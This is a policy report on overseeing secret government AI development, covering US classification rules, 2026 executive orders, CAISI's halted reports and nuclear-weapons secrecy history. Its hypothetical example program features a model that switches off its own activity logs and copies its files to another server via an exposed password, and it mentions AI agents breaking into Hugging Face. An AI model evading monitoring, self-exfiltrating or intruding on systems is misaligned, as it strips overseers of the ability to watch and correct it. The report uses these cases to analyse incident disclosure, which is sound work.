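# Oversight and Accountability of Classified AI Development

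## What classification is and how far it reaches frontier AI

Classification is the system by which a government marks information as secret, and limits who may see it, because its release could damage national security. In the United States it covers weapons designs, spy satellites, codebreaking and much else. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, developed almost entirely outside this system. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models, sell access to them, and publish some of what they learn about the dangers, which researchers, journalists, regulators and courts check as best they can.

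The US government has begun to classify parts of this work. In June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered a secret test of AI models' hacking abilities, and three days later he told national security agencies that they may develop their own AI. If frontier development moved into secret programs, most of the people who now check its safety would no longer be able to see it. Oversight means watching a program's conduct with the power to obtain information about it, and accountability is the program's duty to explain its conduct to someone who can impose consequences. Both are still possible in secret programs, but secrecy changes who can oversee a program or hold it to account, and the change depends on the kind of secrecy.

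### One fact and who may see it

In a hypothetical case, which this report calls the example program, a US intelligence agency hires a private AI company to train a frontier model in a secured data center. The agency runs the work as a special access program, the most restricted kind of classified program. During a safety test, engineers discover that the model can switch off the software that records its actions.

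If nobody classifies that fact, anyone may know it. The company can publish it in a safety report, and a rival can check its own models for the same behavior.

Now suppose an official marks it Secret. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order behind most US classification, sets three levels by the harm officials would expect from a leak: "damage" to national security for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. To see a Secret fact, a person needs a clearance, which is an official finding, based on a background investigation, that the government can trust them with information up to that level. In the late 2010s, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence counted roughly four million people with eligibility at some level, more than a million of them for Top Secret. Few academic AI researchers and almost no foreign researchers are among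 them.

A security clearance alone does not give someone access to classified information. Whoever holds the information must also decide that the person needs it for their duties, a rule known as need to know. A cleared submarine engineer does not need information about a classified AI program. On a strict reading, neither does a cleared safety researcher at another agency, even if her own model might be behaving the same way as the program's model, because the program is not part of her job.

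Agencies can divide the information further into compartments, open only to people whom managers approve individually. Our safety researcher might hold a Top Secret clearance, convince everyone that she needs the fact, and still have to wait to be added to the access list. A special access program restricts access further, with its own roster and facilities and sometimes extra vetting. Under the 2009 order, only a few very senior officials may create one, and only if they find that ordinary safeguards are insufficient. The government acknowledges some of these programs but keeps the existence of others secret, so an outsider cannot ask them for the fact about the logging software without knowing that they exist.

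Restricted Data, by contrast, is secret from the moment it exists, without an official having to classify it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 applies this category to information about the design of nuclear weapons or the production of their fuel, and there is no equivalent category for AI. The logging fact would not qualify, but if the same model worked out a new detail of warhead design, that output probably would, and seeing it would require a clearance that covers nuclear weapons information.

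The 2009 order lets officials classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that is produced by or for the government. A private company that trains a model with its own money on its own machines therefore stays mostly outside the system, and usually encounters classification through a government contract.

### Who checks frontier AI now

Current checks are patchy and depend heavily on companies' willingness to share information. The table shows what information each group uses and what it would lose if the government classified the work.

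| Who checks | What they work from now | What they would lose |
|---|---|---|
| The companies | Safety reports on new models, accounts of incidents | A public audience; reports would go to the sponsoring agency |
| Outside evaluators | Access to models before or after release, for a few of them from desks inside the company | Access, unless they get clearances and a place on the roster; the freedom to publish |
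| Independent researchers | Public models and published papers | The model itself, and any chance to repeat a test |
| The press | Staff who talk, leaked documents, public records | Most lawful sources; an employee who talks may face prosecution |
| Regulators | Testing agreements, mandatory reports, subpoenas | Most of their reach, if they lack cleared staff or the law exempts national security work |
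| Courts | Evidence that the parties must hand over in a lawsuit | Evidence over which the government claims the state secrets privilege, its right to keep material out of court |

Events in the summer and fall of 2026 show some of these checks at work. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the company described how the agents had coordinated, as Nolan (2026) noted in August in the Fortune article *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. The New York Times then reported something OpenAI had not volunteered, that its executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu (2026) in the Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. In a special access program, OpenAI's account would have stayed on classified networks, and the employees behind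 the Times report would have risked prison.

Regulators start from a weaker position. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, notes that the federal government's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency and left out other frontier companies. The Commerce Department's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has since stopped issuing public reports. Some newer laws require more but make exceptions for national security. California's 2025 frontier AI law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks but allows them to redact material for national security reasons, and the European Union's AI Act exempts systems built exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

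Clearances could restore some of what the table lists as lost. Evaluators and judges' clerks can get them. Independent researchers are harder to replace, because much of the value of their work depends on the people running the program not having chosen them.

### Use, testing and development

"Classified AI" covers at least three activities, though people often speak of it as one thing. The public loses much more in some of these activities than in others.

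Classified use, in which an agency runs a commercial model on a secret network, is well established. Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies in 2024. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for customers who work in classified settings. The agency's questions and the model's answers are secret, but the underlying model is close to one that anybody can test, so public safety research still applies. It is less clear how much of that research applies to customized versions. Anthropic said its Claude Gov models refuse less often when they handle classified material, and outsiders cannot measure what else differs.

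In classified testing, the tests are secret, but the model may be on public sale. Sometimes the secrecy is unavoidable. Checking a chatbot's answers about warhead design, for example, requires knowing the correct answers, which are Restricted Data. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department's weapons agency, had been testing Claude on such questions in a top secret environment. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues more generally that no private company can replicate the government's access to classified intelligence, its weapons expertise and its secure computing. The public knows that such tests happen and can still examine the model by other means, but it rarely learns the results.

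In classified development, the model itself is secret, along with its training, its failures and perhaps its existence. As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly acknowledged program of this kind for a frontier model. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because some special access programs are secret by design. Data centers large enough for frontier training are hard to hide, but satellite photographs do not reveal whose model is inside. The public can examine the directives that Trump signed in 2026, which mostly cover testing and use but do not rule out classified development.

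### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up two things.

The first is a classified benchmarking process that tests how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codebreaking and signals intelligence agency, uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so even the company that built a model has no firm right to its results. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. The model in the example program might be designated for its skill at breaking into networks, but the order doesn't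 require anyone to check whether it tampers with its own logs.

The second is a voluntary framework for early access. A developer may ask the government whether a model qualifies, and may then hand it over for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Press accounts often describe this, not quite accurately, as 30 days before public release. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

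The Congressional Research Service said dangerous models could slip through if developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short to find the problem. Secret work leaves another gap, because the 30 days are counted back from a planned release to partners outside the government. An agency that trains a model for itself and never releases it has no release date to count from.

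On August 4, 2026, the White House went through its finished framework for evaluating AI models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but declined to publish it. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) described the motive as unclear, possibly national security, a wish to avoid comment from outside experts, or something else. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules". Nolan reported that smaller labs were also unhappy. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

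The benchmark is classified, so under classification rules an official has to take responsibility for the decision, and the marking should carry a date or event for declassification. The framework is unpublished but not classified, and no official seems to have explained the basis for not publishing it.

People still disagree about how voluntary the arrangement is. According to Fortune, the government effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market in June by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company on security before they returned. An October article in Lawfare, a national security law publication, called the result a de facto licensing system. Companies that saw this happen to a competitor may not feel free to decline a review, despite the order's disclaimers. The public has not seen the rules, so it cannot compare the government's conduct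 with them.

### NSPM-11 and its classified annex

The second June directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), deals with the government's own AI. Trump signed it on June 5. It mainly calls for agencies to get the best commercial models to soldiers and intelligence officers without delay. It also allows agencies to customize AI or "develop AI technologies internally" where a commercial product is unsuitable "due to security or mission limitations".

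This permission does not show that anyone has begun to train a frontier model, but other parts of the memorandum would make such training easier. Officials had 90 days to draw up a plan for advanced computing, which should include high-security facilities for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale" and a test range for national security uses. The Energy Department is also to apply the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in late 2025, to national security work. The Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes the project's core as a shared platform that draws on the national laboratories' supercomputers.

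The memorandum also requires agencies to make sure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The model in the example program fails that definition because it can switch off the monitor, but it is unclear who would find out. The NSA and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, until early October, to submit standard testing methods "at appropriate classification levels", with publication only "where appropriate". Commanders and agency heads are responsible for keeping AI use lawful. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the document "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

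NSPM-11's classified annex on "sensitive national security issues" was due within 90 days, by September 3. There appears to be no public report that the White House issued it. President Joe Biden's 2024 AI memorandum, which NSPM-11 replaces, also had a classified annex, and the White House (2024) indicated some of what it covered, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI. The public text of NSPM-11 gives no similar indication. If rules for developing models in secret exist, the annex would be a natural place for them, but only cleared readers could check.

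### The September order, the accord and the task force

On September 29 Trump signed another executive order, which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". It matters little here because it keeps the existing statutory definition of AI, as Giella (2026) explained on December 6 in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. That period ended on November 28, and Giella's article mentions only the existing definition. Agencies are using both terms, so anyone searching government records for AI programs should try both.

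OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence the same day. Trump called it "morally binding". According to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), it commits the companies to four layers of controls and auditing: controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Basu read the pact as industry self-regulation, with a vague reference to future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it and called it only "a start". An agency that trains its own model is not a party to it. If the company in the example program had signed, its auditors would still need the agency's permission to enter the data center.

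Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4, as reported in CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Giella credits Clayton's group with recent guidance on corporate compliance, but the article links to a Justice Department announcement about that department's own Super Intelligence Task Force, so the two groups may have been confused. Under the 2009 classification order, the director of national intelligence also creates special access programs for intelligence activities. The person leading the government's AI effort could therefore also decide to place an AI program under the tightest access limits.

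### The case for secrecy

The strongest reason for secrecy is to prevent theft. A trained model is a set of files, so a thief who copies them gets the product without paying for the training. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the leading labs were handing their key secrets to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter", and that the government would end up running the decisive work in secure facilities. Trump's Executive Order 14409 made it policy to protect American inventions from "exploitation and theft by adversaries".

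Some test results are also dangerous in themselves because attackers could misuse them. For example, a detailed report on how a model broke into a power company's network could show an attacker how to do the same.

Rivalry with China is another factor. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks. In NSPM-11, the White House stated its aim as "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries.

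Most of these proponents want secrecy to come with supervision. Aschenbrenner defended a government project partly because he trusted a public chain of command, backed by Congress and the courts, more than the unchecked authority of a company's chief executive. NSPM-11 promises "rigorous oversight". OpenAI wants democratic processes to settle the biggest decisions about frontier AI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a paper on how to run a single national project safely, makes more concrete proposals. It recommends that a board approve red lines on how much authority AI systems may hold, and that oversight requirements grow as AI speeds up the project's own research.

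The promises differ in how binding they would be. NSPM-11 places accountability inside the chain of command and creates no right that an outsider could enforce. The arguments for secrecy also do not cover all of a program's information. They seem very strong for model files and training methods, but they are weaker for the finding that a model can disable its own logs. An attacker might learn something from that finding, but nobody could use it to rebuild the model, and every other developer would want to know about it.

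### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House national security lawyer, has made the most developed case that AI will strain the oversight of secret agencies. *The Double Black Box* (2025) describes national security work as already a black box to the public. Democracies rely on overseers such as congressional committees, judges, inspectors general and agency lawyers to examine that work on the public's behalf. Many advanced AI systems are a second black box, because even their developers cannot fully explain why they produce a given output. When agencies use these systems, even overseers with access to the secret work cannot fully understand how the systems reach their results.

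The argument has force because these overseers depend on explanations, as when a committee asks officials why they acted and tests the answer against the law and the evidence. In the example program, a cleared senator could learn that the model switched off its logging, and when, but the engineers might have only a few guesses about why. Officials who do not understand a system also cannot warn overseers about it, so the weakness affects internal checks as well as external ones.

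Deeks has also looked to less formal checks, including technology companies, which know their products and can refuse to cooperate. NSPM-11 weakens this check by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the agencies depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. The military has good reason to want this rule, since no commander wants a supplier to be able to switch off a system during a war. But the rule also prevents a contractor who discovers a dangerous flaw after delivery from acting on it alone.

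She proposes more structure for national security AI and does not oppose its use. In a 2023 Lawfare essay, she suggested treating high-risk national security AI somewhat like covert action, where the president must personally approve an operation and notify Congress.

People are arguably black boxes too. The reasons officials give after the fact may not be the real ones, whereas engineers can run a model a thousand times under varied conditions and count what it does. But such tests only help overseers who have the access and skill to run them, or who can trust someone else to do so.

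A second reservation is that Deeks writes mainly about agencies that use AI to help make decisions, such as those about targets or surveillance, and less about the training of new models. A training program produces many records that are easy to understand, such as budgets, test results, approvals and written objections from staff. Without understanding the model, an inspector general can find out whether managers heard about the logging failure and carried on anyway. Whether the model will repeat the failure is a technical question, and the inspector needs evaluators with access to the model to answer it.

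## Deciding what to classify and what to leave open

An official first decides whether to classify the model's logging failure, which affects whether anyone outside the example program learns about it. Under Executive Order 13526, only an "original classification authority" can make that decision. These authorities are the president, the vice president, agency heads, and officials who have received the power from them in writing. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that monitors the classification system, reported about 2,200 of them in fiscal year 2016.

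The official must be satisfied on four points. The government must own or control the information, or have had it produced. The information must fall under one of eight subjects, which include intelligence methods, technology related to national security, and the vulnerabilities of systems that matter to national security. The official must judge that its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe that damage. The official does not have to write the description at the time, but must be able to supply one if somebody later challenges the decision. If there is significant doubt, the information should stay unclassified.

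The logging failure would probably pass. It is a vulnerability, and a foreign intelligence service that had broken into the data center could use it to hide what it was doing.

### From one decision to thousands of markings

Most people who mark documents Secret have no authority to decide what is classified. They apply a decision someone else made, usually by looking it up in a classification guide, which lists the facts about a program that are classified, at what level and for how long. Suppose the example program's guide says "failures of model monitoring: Top Secret, 25 years". An engineer who emails a colleague about a failure must mark the email Top Secret. A manager who turns the email into a slide and a budget officer who mentions the failure in a hardware request must mark those documents Top Secret too. None of them has to consider whether disclosing the fact in that form would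 harm the country.

For fiscal year 2016, the Information Security Oversight Office reported about 39,000 original classification decisions and 55 million derivative ones, or roughly 1,400 derivative decisions for each original one. Derivative classifiers apply earlier decisions to new documents, often by following a classification guide, so an error in a guide can do far more damage than an error in marking a single document.

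Anyone with authorized access to classified information can challenge its marking. The agency must provide an impartial review and may not retaliate, and the challenger can appeal to a panel of officials from several agencies. Few people do this, and in the mid-2010s agencies reported fewer than a thousand formal challenges a year. In a special access program, only people on the program's roster can bring a challenge, so most potential challengers depend on the program's managers for their work.

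Outsiders can request a declassification review or sue under the Freedom of Information Act. *Exemption 1*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, explains that the act's exemption for secrets covers only records that are "in fact properly classified". But a requester must know enough about a record to describe it.

The order doesn't cover most research that a company does for itself, and Congress would have trouble changing that. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that courts would treat the classification of private AI research as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it is published. The government can defend such a ban only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. They cite the Atomic Energy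 Act as a precedent for a classification law that covers private work.

### The rule against hiding mistakes

Section 1.7 of the order forbids officials to classify information in order to "conceal violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error" or to "prevent embarrassment to a person, organization, or agency". It also bars them from doing so to restrain competition or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. Ronald Reagan's earlier order (White House, 1982) had much the same wording about lawbreaking and inefficiency.

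The White House's *EO 13526* requires original classifiers to take yearly training that covers topics including how to avoid overclassification and the sanctions for classifying improperly. These sanctions range from a reprimand to dismissal, and in principle they apply to officials who classify too much as well as to those who leak.

In practice, violations of the rule are very hard to prove because they depend on the official's motive. Disclosing the logging failure would embarrass the example program's managers, but it might also help a foreign spy. An official who classifies the failure can cite that security risk, and nobody can easily show that the real reason was embarrassment. The agency whose officials classified the information is also largely responsible for enforcing the rule.

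One well-documented attempt to enforce the order failed. In 2011, J. William Leonard, who had run ISOO under President George W. Bush, filed a complaint about the classification of an internal NSA document. Prosecutors had used the document against Thomas Drake, an NSA official accused of mishandling secrets. Leonard considered its classification so plainly unjustified that he asked for sanctions against the officials responsible. ISOO, by then under another director, rejected the complaint in 2012. Leonard has said he knows of no one the government has punished for classifying information improperly.

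The 2009 order appears to still be in force. The Biden administration began reviewing it in 2022 but did not issue a replacement, and there is no public sign that Trump has replaced it or amended section 1.7. It's harder to be sure that officials follow the order as written. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed a Justice Department legal opinion that a president may depart from an executive order without issuing a new one. On that view, a president could waive section 1.7 for one program without changing the published text.

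### How much is overclassified

Nobody knows what share of classified information should be open. Many figures exist, but they measure different things, and the most quotable ones are guesses.

The Moynihan Commission, a bipartisan body created by Congress and chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, reported in 1997 that the government kept too many secrets and protected the important ones badly. This was an informed judgment based on about two years of hearings, interviews and agency records. The commission didn't check the markings on a random sample of documents. Its figures for the volume of secrets, including roughly 400,000 new Top Secret markings in 1995, came from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO).

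ISOO's totals are closer to counts, but they are still partly estimates, since many agencies sampled their output and extrapolated. The total for derivative classifications fell from 95 million in fiscal year 2012 to 55 million four years later, but it is unclear how much of the fall reflects less secrecy and how much reflects different counting. ISOO later stopped collecting the totals because it no longer trusted them. It also put the cost of the classification system at $18.4 billion for fiscal year 2017, based on agencies' own estimates of spending on guards, vetting, secure computers and other security measures. Much of that spending would be necessary even if every marking were correct.

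The best evidence on error rates in classification is an audit that ISOO published in 2006. Several agencies had pulled at least 25,315 records from the open shelves of the National Archives on the ground that they were still secret. The auditors examined 1,353 of them and found that 64% met the standard for classification, 24% clearly did not and 12% were questionable. The records were old and had already been public, so the error rate for a new AI program could be much higher or lower.

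Inspectors general have looked at more recent documents. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* covers the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010, which required these audits. In 2013 the Justice Department's inspector general found no sign of widespread misclassification in the documents sampled, though some contained errors. The Pentagon's inspector general also found some overclassification, but did not believe that anyone had done it to hide lawbreaking or embarrassment. I would not read too much into either result, because the samples were small and the auditors mostly checked whether staff had followed the rules and guides. A document that follows its guide will pass such a check even if the guide makes too much secret.

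Officials who have handled many secrets tend to give much higher figures. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, told a House hearing that perhaps half of classified information was overclassified. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said that three quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been secret. Rodney McDaniel, a National Security Council official under Reagan, thought that only about a tenth of classification protected real secrets. All three were estimating from the papers that crossed their own desks, often policy memos and briefings, which may be overclassified more often than technical files.

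Overclassification seems to be common, but the audits don't support a reliable percentage. They are even less informative about AI, because no published audit covers model evaluations or safety incidents.

The incentives all favor classifying too much. An employee who leaves a secret unmarked can lose their clearance and career, and one who discloses it deliberately may go to prison. There is no penalty for marking too much, and it saves the time needed to work out which paragraphs are harmless. An office can also use secrecy to keep rivals out of its decisions. In a 2011 report for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Elizabeth Goitein and David Shapiro proposed requiring classifiers to write short explanations of their decisions and auditing individual officials at random, with penalties for repeated mistakes. These measures would take staff time, and nervous officials might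 leave dangerous facts unmarked, but without something like them officials have almost no reason to classify less.

### The halt to CAISI's public reports

The most important recent case in AI may not involve classification. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, used to publish some of what it found. In September 2025 and May 2026 it released evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. By the second release, the administration was already intervening in the unit. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* recounts that the White House removed the unit's new director, Collin Burns, in April, four days into the job. In May the Commerce Department deleted, without explanation, part of a web page about agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft.

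On June 9, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The reason was growing concern that people could misuse advanced models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing models internally. Some officials complained that the order was giving a new group work that CAISI already did. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

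Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter dated June 26. Budd (2026) agreed that the government had to protect critical infrastructure and praised the NSA's expertise. But he argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's published work had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. He asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, to let the unit publish "to the extent possible", a modest request that leaves the administration to decide what is possible.

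In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, raised concerns that CAISI had stopped publishing what it learned about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026). But his letter (Khanna, 2026) also quotes a July evaluation by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, which found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The halt therefore either had exceptions or did not apply to the British institute.

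Publication has resumed only in part. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that in October the company Scale released a test of chemistry risks developed with CAISI, which is now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On November 8, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), still described the unit as having stopped publishing its research. Two weeks later, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced that the unit was seeking public comments on draft guidance. These documents help others run tests, but there is no sign that the unit has resumed publishing its own reports on how particular models performed.

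Security is a good reason to withhold reports that would show attackers how to copy what a model did, but not the findings on censorship, which nobody could use to build a weapon. A short blanket pause might still have been sensible while officials identified the sensitive reports, but this one has lasted about six months.

There is also no public evidence that anyone classified the withheld reports. If officials simply told CAISI not to publish, nobody had to identify the damage that publication would cause or set a date for release, CAISI's staff have no marking to challenge, and Section 1.7 does not apply. Despite its faults, the classification order would have given staff more grounds to contest the decision.

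The same problem affects the government's unpublished framework for testing frontier models. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project. The suit led to an agreement in September, but Cairncross's office then declined to hand over key documents. The act also has exemptions for material such as internal deliberations, so an agency can sometimes withhold a document without defending it as a national security secret.

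### Splitting one incident into six facts

Both the CAISI halt and the sample guide line treat a whole subject as a single secret, but a subject can usually be divided. Suppose the model in the example program switches off its logs for six hours during a test and, while they are off, copies part of its own files to another server in the building. Engineers find the copy the next day and delete it. Logging slowed the model down, and they trace the behavior to a training method that rewarded speed. The model could switch off the logs because someone had left an administrator's password in a file it could read. The engineers change the training, remove the password and move the logs to separate hardware the model cannot control.

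An official could reasonably decide as follows.

| Fact | Best argument for withholding it | Whom secrecy protects | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| That it happened | It could confirm that a secret program exists | The country, if the program is unacknowledged; otherwise only the program | Release, without naming the program |
| Date | A spy in the network could work out whether the engineers had noticed the spy's own activity | The country, but only for the exact day | Release the year and quarter |
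| Severity | It hints at how capable the model is | Mostly the program | Release, on a simple scale |
| Cause | It could reveal a valuable training method | The country, for the method; the program, for the poor choice of reward | Release the general cause, classify the method |
| Weakness exposed | Attackers could exploit it here or in similar systems | The country, until engineers fix it | Classify until the fix is in place everywhere |
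| Remedy | It tells an intruder what defenses to expect | The country, for the exact setup; otherwise the program | Release the principle, classify the setup |

The first row is the hardest to decide. If the government denies having such a program, even an anonymous notice could reveal it, because few organizations could have had the accident. Unclassified facts can also reveal something new when combined, and the 2009 order lets officials classify such a collection. The incident could instead go into a periodic summary with others from companies and agencies, but that works only if there are enough others to hide it among.

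There is a serious historical argument for withholding the cause. In 1940, as Mark and Scher recount, physicists led by Leo Szilard held back several papers, including one with a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the measurement themselves, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of. Withholding that one result may have delayed a rival by years. A description of how the example model went wrong might likewise show a rival which training methods are worth trying.

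I think this justifies keeping the training method secret, but not the general cause. Szilard wanted the German project to fail, and its failure was no danger to anyone else. But if a rival's AI model switches off its logs and escapes, the harm may not stay in the rival's country. Keeping the cause secret would also mean that American developers miss the warning.

The civilian side of government has started to consider how to share such warnings. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarizes a May meeting with more than 400 participants and lists sharing incident information as an area for future work. A developer who received the example program's warning would need to know the general cause and the principle of the remedy, but would learn very little more from the program's name, the password or the exact date.

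To get that result, the program would need to give each of the six facts its own line in its guide before an accident happened. If the guide says only "details of safety incidents: Top Secret", the engineer who writes the report has to mark everything in it Top Secret, including the advice not to leave passwords where a model can read them.

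## Separating the safety regulator from the program: the nuclear weapons complex

The managers who write a program's classification guide decide what outsiders learn about its accidents. In the US nuclear weapons complex, the government plants that made bomb material and assembled the bombs, the same organization also judged whether the work was safe. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which took over the wartime Manhattan Project on January 1, 1947, set production targets, hired companies to run the plants, wrote the safety rules and checked whether the companies followed them. It also classified much of what it found.

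Congress later recognized this conflict of interest, but only in the AEC's civilian work. In 1974 it abolished the commission, largely because the AEC both promoted and licensed nuclear power, and gave the licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The weapons plants passed to a successor agency and then, in 1977, to the new Energy Department, and they remained self-regulated. A utility that wanted to build a reactor had to satisfy an outside regulator and face public hearings, while the Energy Department could run a reactor that made plutonium for bombs without doing either.

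### Hanford and the Green Run

Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium by irradiating uranium fuel in reactors and dissolving it in acid. Dissolving the fuel released iodine-131, a radioactive gas that collects in the thyroid gland. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so operators could cut the release by letting the fuel sit for a few months before dissolving it. During the war they were in too much of a hurry to wait. From 1944 to 1947 the plant released nearly 685,000 curies of iodine-131, according to the 1995 *ACHRE Report* by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, a panel appointed by President Bill Clinton. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island released roughly 20 curies. The Hanford estimate comes from daily operating records, which the National Academies' *Objectives and Goals of HEDR* describes as comprehensive.

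On December 3, 1949, Hanford deliberately released a large amount of radioactive gas. The Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb, and the Air Force wanted to practice finding plutonium plants by the gases they gave off. Hanford had cleaned up its exhaust so well that aircraft could not detect it more than two miles away. The Air Force, the AEC and General Electric, which ran the site, therefore agreed to create a stronger plume. Workers dissolved fuel that had cooled for 16 days instead of the usual 90 to 100 and did not use the scrubbers that normally removed about 90% of the iodine. The release, which insiders called the Green Run, included about 8,000 curies of iodine-131. Counting other radioactive gases, the total was almost 28,000 curies, according to *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a study by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress.

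The weather turned out badly for the test, but Jack Healy, a radiation safety specialist at Hanford, decided the evening before to go ahead. The plume hung over the area for several days. Contamination on some vegetation briefly reached 400 times the permanent limit meant to protect livestock. Herbert Parker, Hanford's manager, called the risk to personnel "negligible" in his monthly report, but he added that the safety staff would resist a repeat. Nobody warned the people living downwind. Hanford's experts did not yet know that children who drank milk from cows on contaminated pasture would receive the largest doses. Healy later said Parker would have objected strongly if he had known this.

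The AEC wrote a classified report on the test in 1950 and kept all of it secret for almost four decades. In February 1986 the Energy Department answered requests from activists by releasing 19,000 pages on Hanford's early years, in which reporters and residents found references to the Green Run. The Advisory Committee recounts that auditors working for Senator John Glenn then found twelve more secret releases at various sites, and that later searches by the departments brought the number to several hundred. The committee judged the health effects of these releases too small to distinguish from those of other causes of disease. Routine operations often put the public at much greater risk than these releases did.

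Hanford's managers monitored those routine risks but kept the monitoring secret too. In 1946 they sent a biologist, Karl Herde, to nearby farms posing as an Agriculture Department expert. He measured iodine in the animals' thyroids while security agents distracted the farmers. In 1954 Parker warned that the site might have to close parts of the Columbia River to fishing. Officials worried about the public reaction and about Soviet analysts using contamination figures to calculate how much plutonium Hanford was making. They did not publish the figures or a warning about the fish until many years later.

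The river is a harder case than secrecy meant only to avoid embarrassment, because the security concern was real. The Advisory Committee suggested separating secrecy about the existence of a risk from secrecy about its purpose or the technology behind it. The AEC had good reason to hide why it ran the 1949 test, since the Soviet Union might have learned to disguise its own plants. A notice telling neighbors to stay indoors for a day would have revealed less, though the committee could not say whether even that would have been safe to disclose.

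### Fernald, Rocky Flats and Savannah River

The Feed Materials Production Center in Fernald, Ohio, turned uranium into metal for the reactors. Some neighbors thought it made animal feed because of its name and the checkerboard pattern on its water tower. In late 1984 the plant disclosed that a faulty dust collector had leaked nearly 300 pounds of uranium oxide. Residents then learned that officials had known since 1981 about uranium in wells outside the fence. They sued the contractor, and in 1989 the Energy Department paid $78 million to settle the case. A study for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later estimated that Fernald had released about 310 metric tons of uranium into the air since 1951, more than a thousand times the amount in the leak that had alerted the neighbors.

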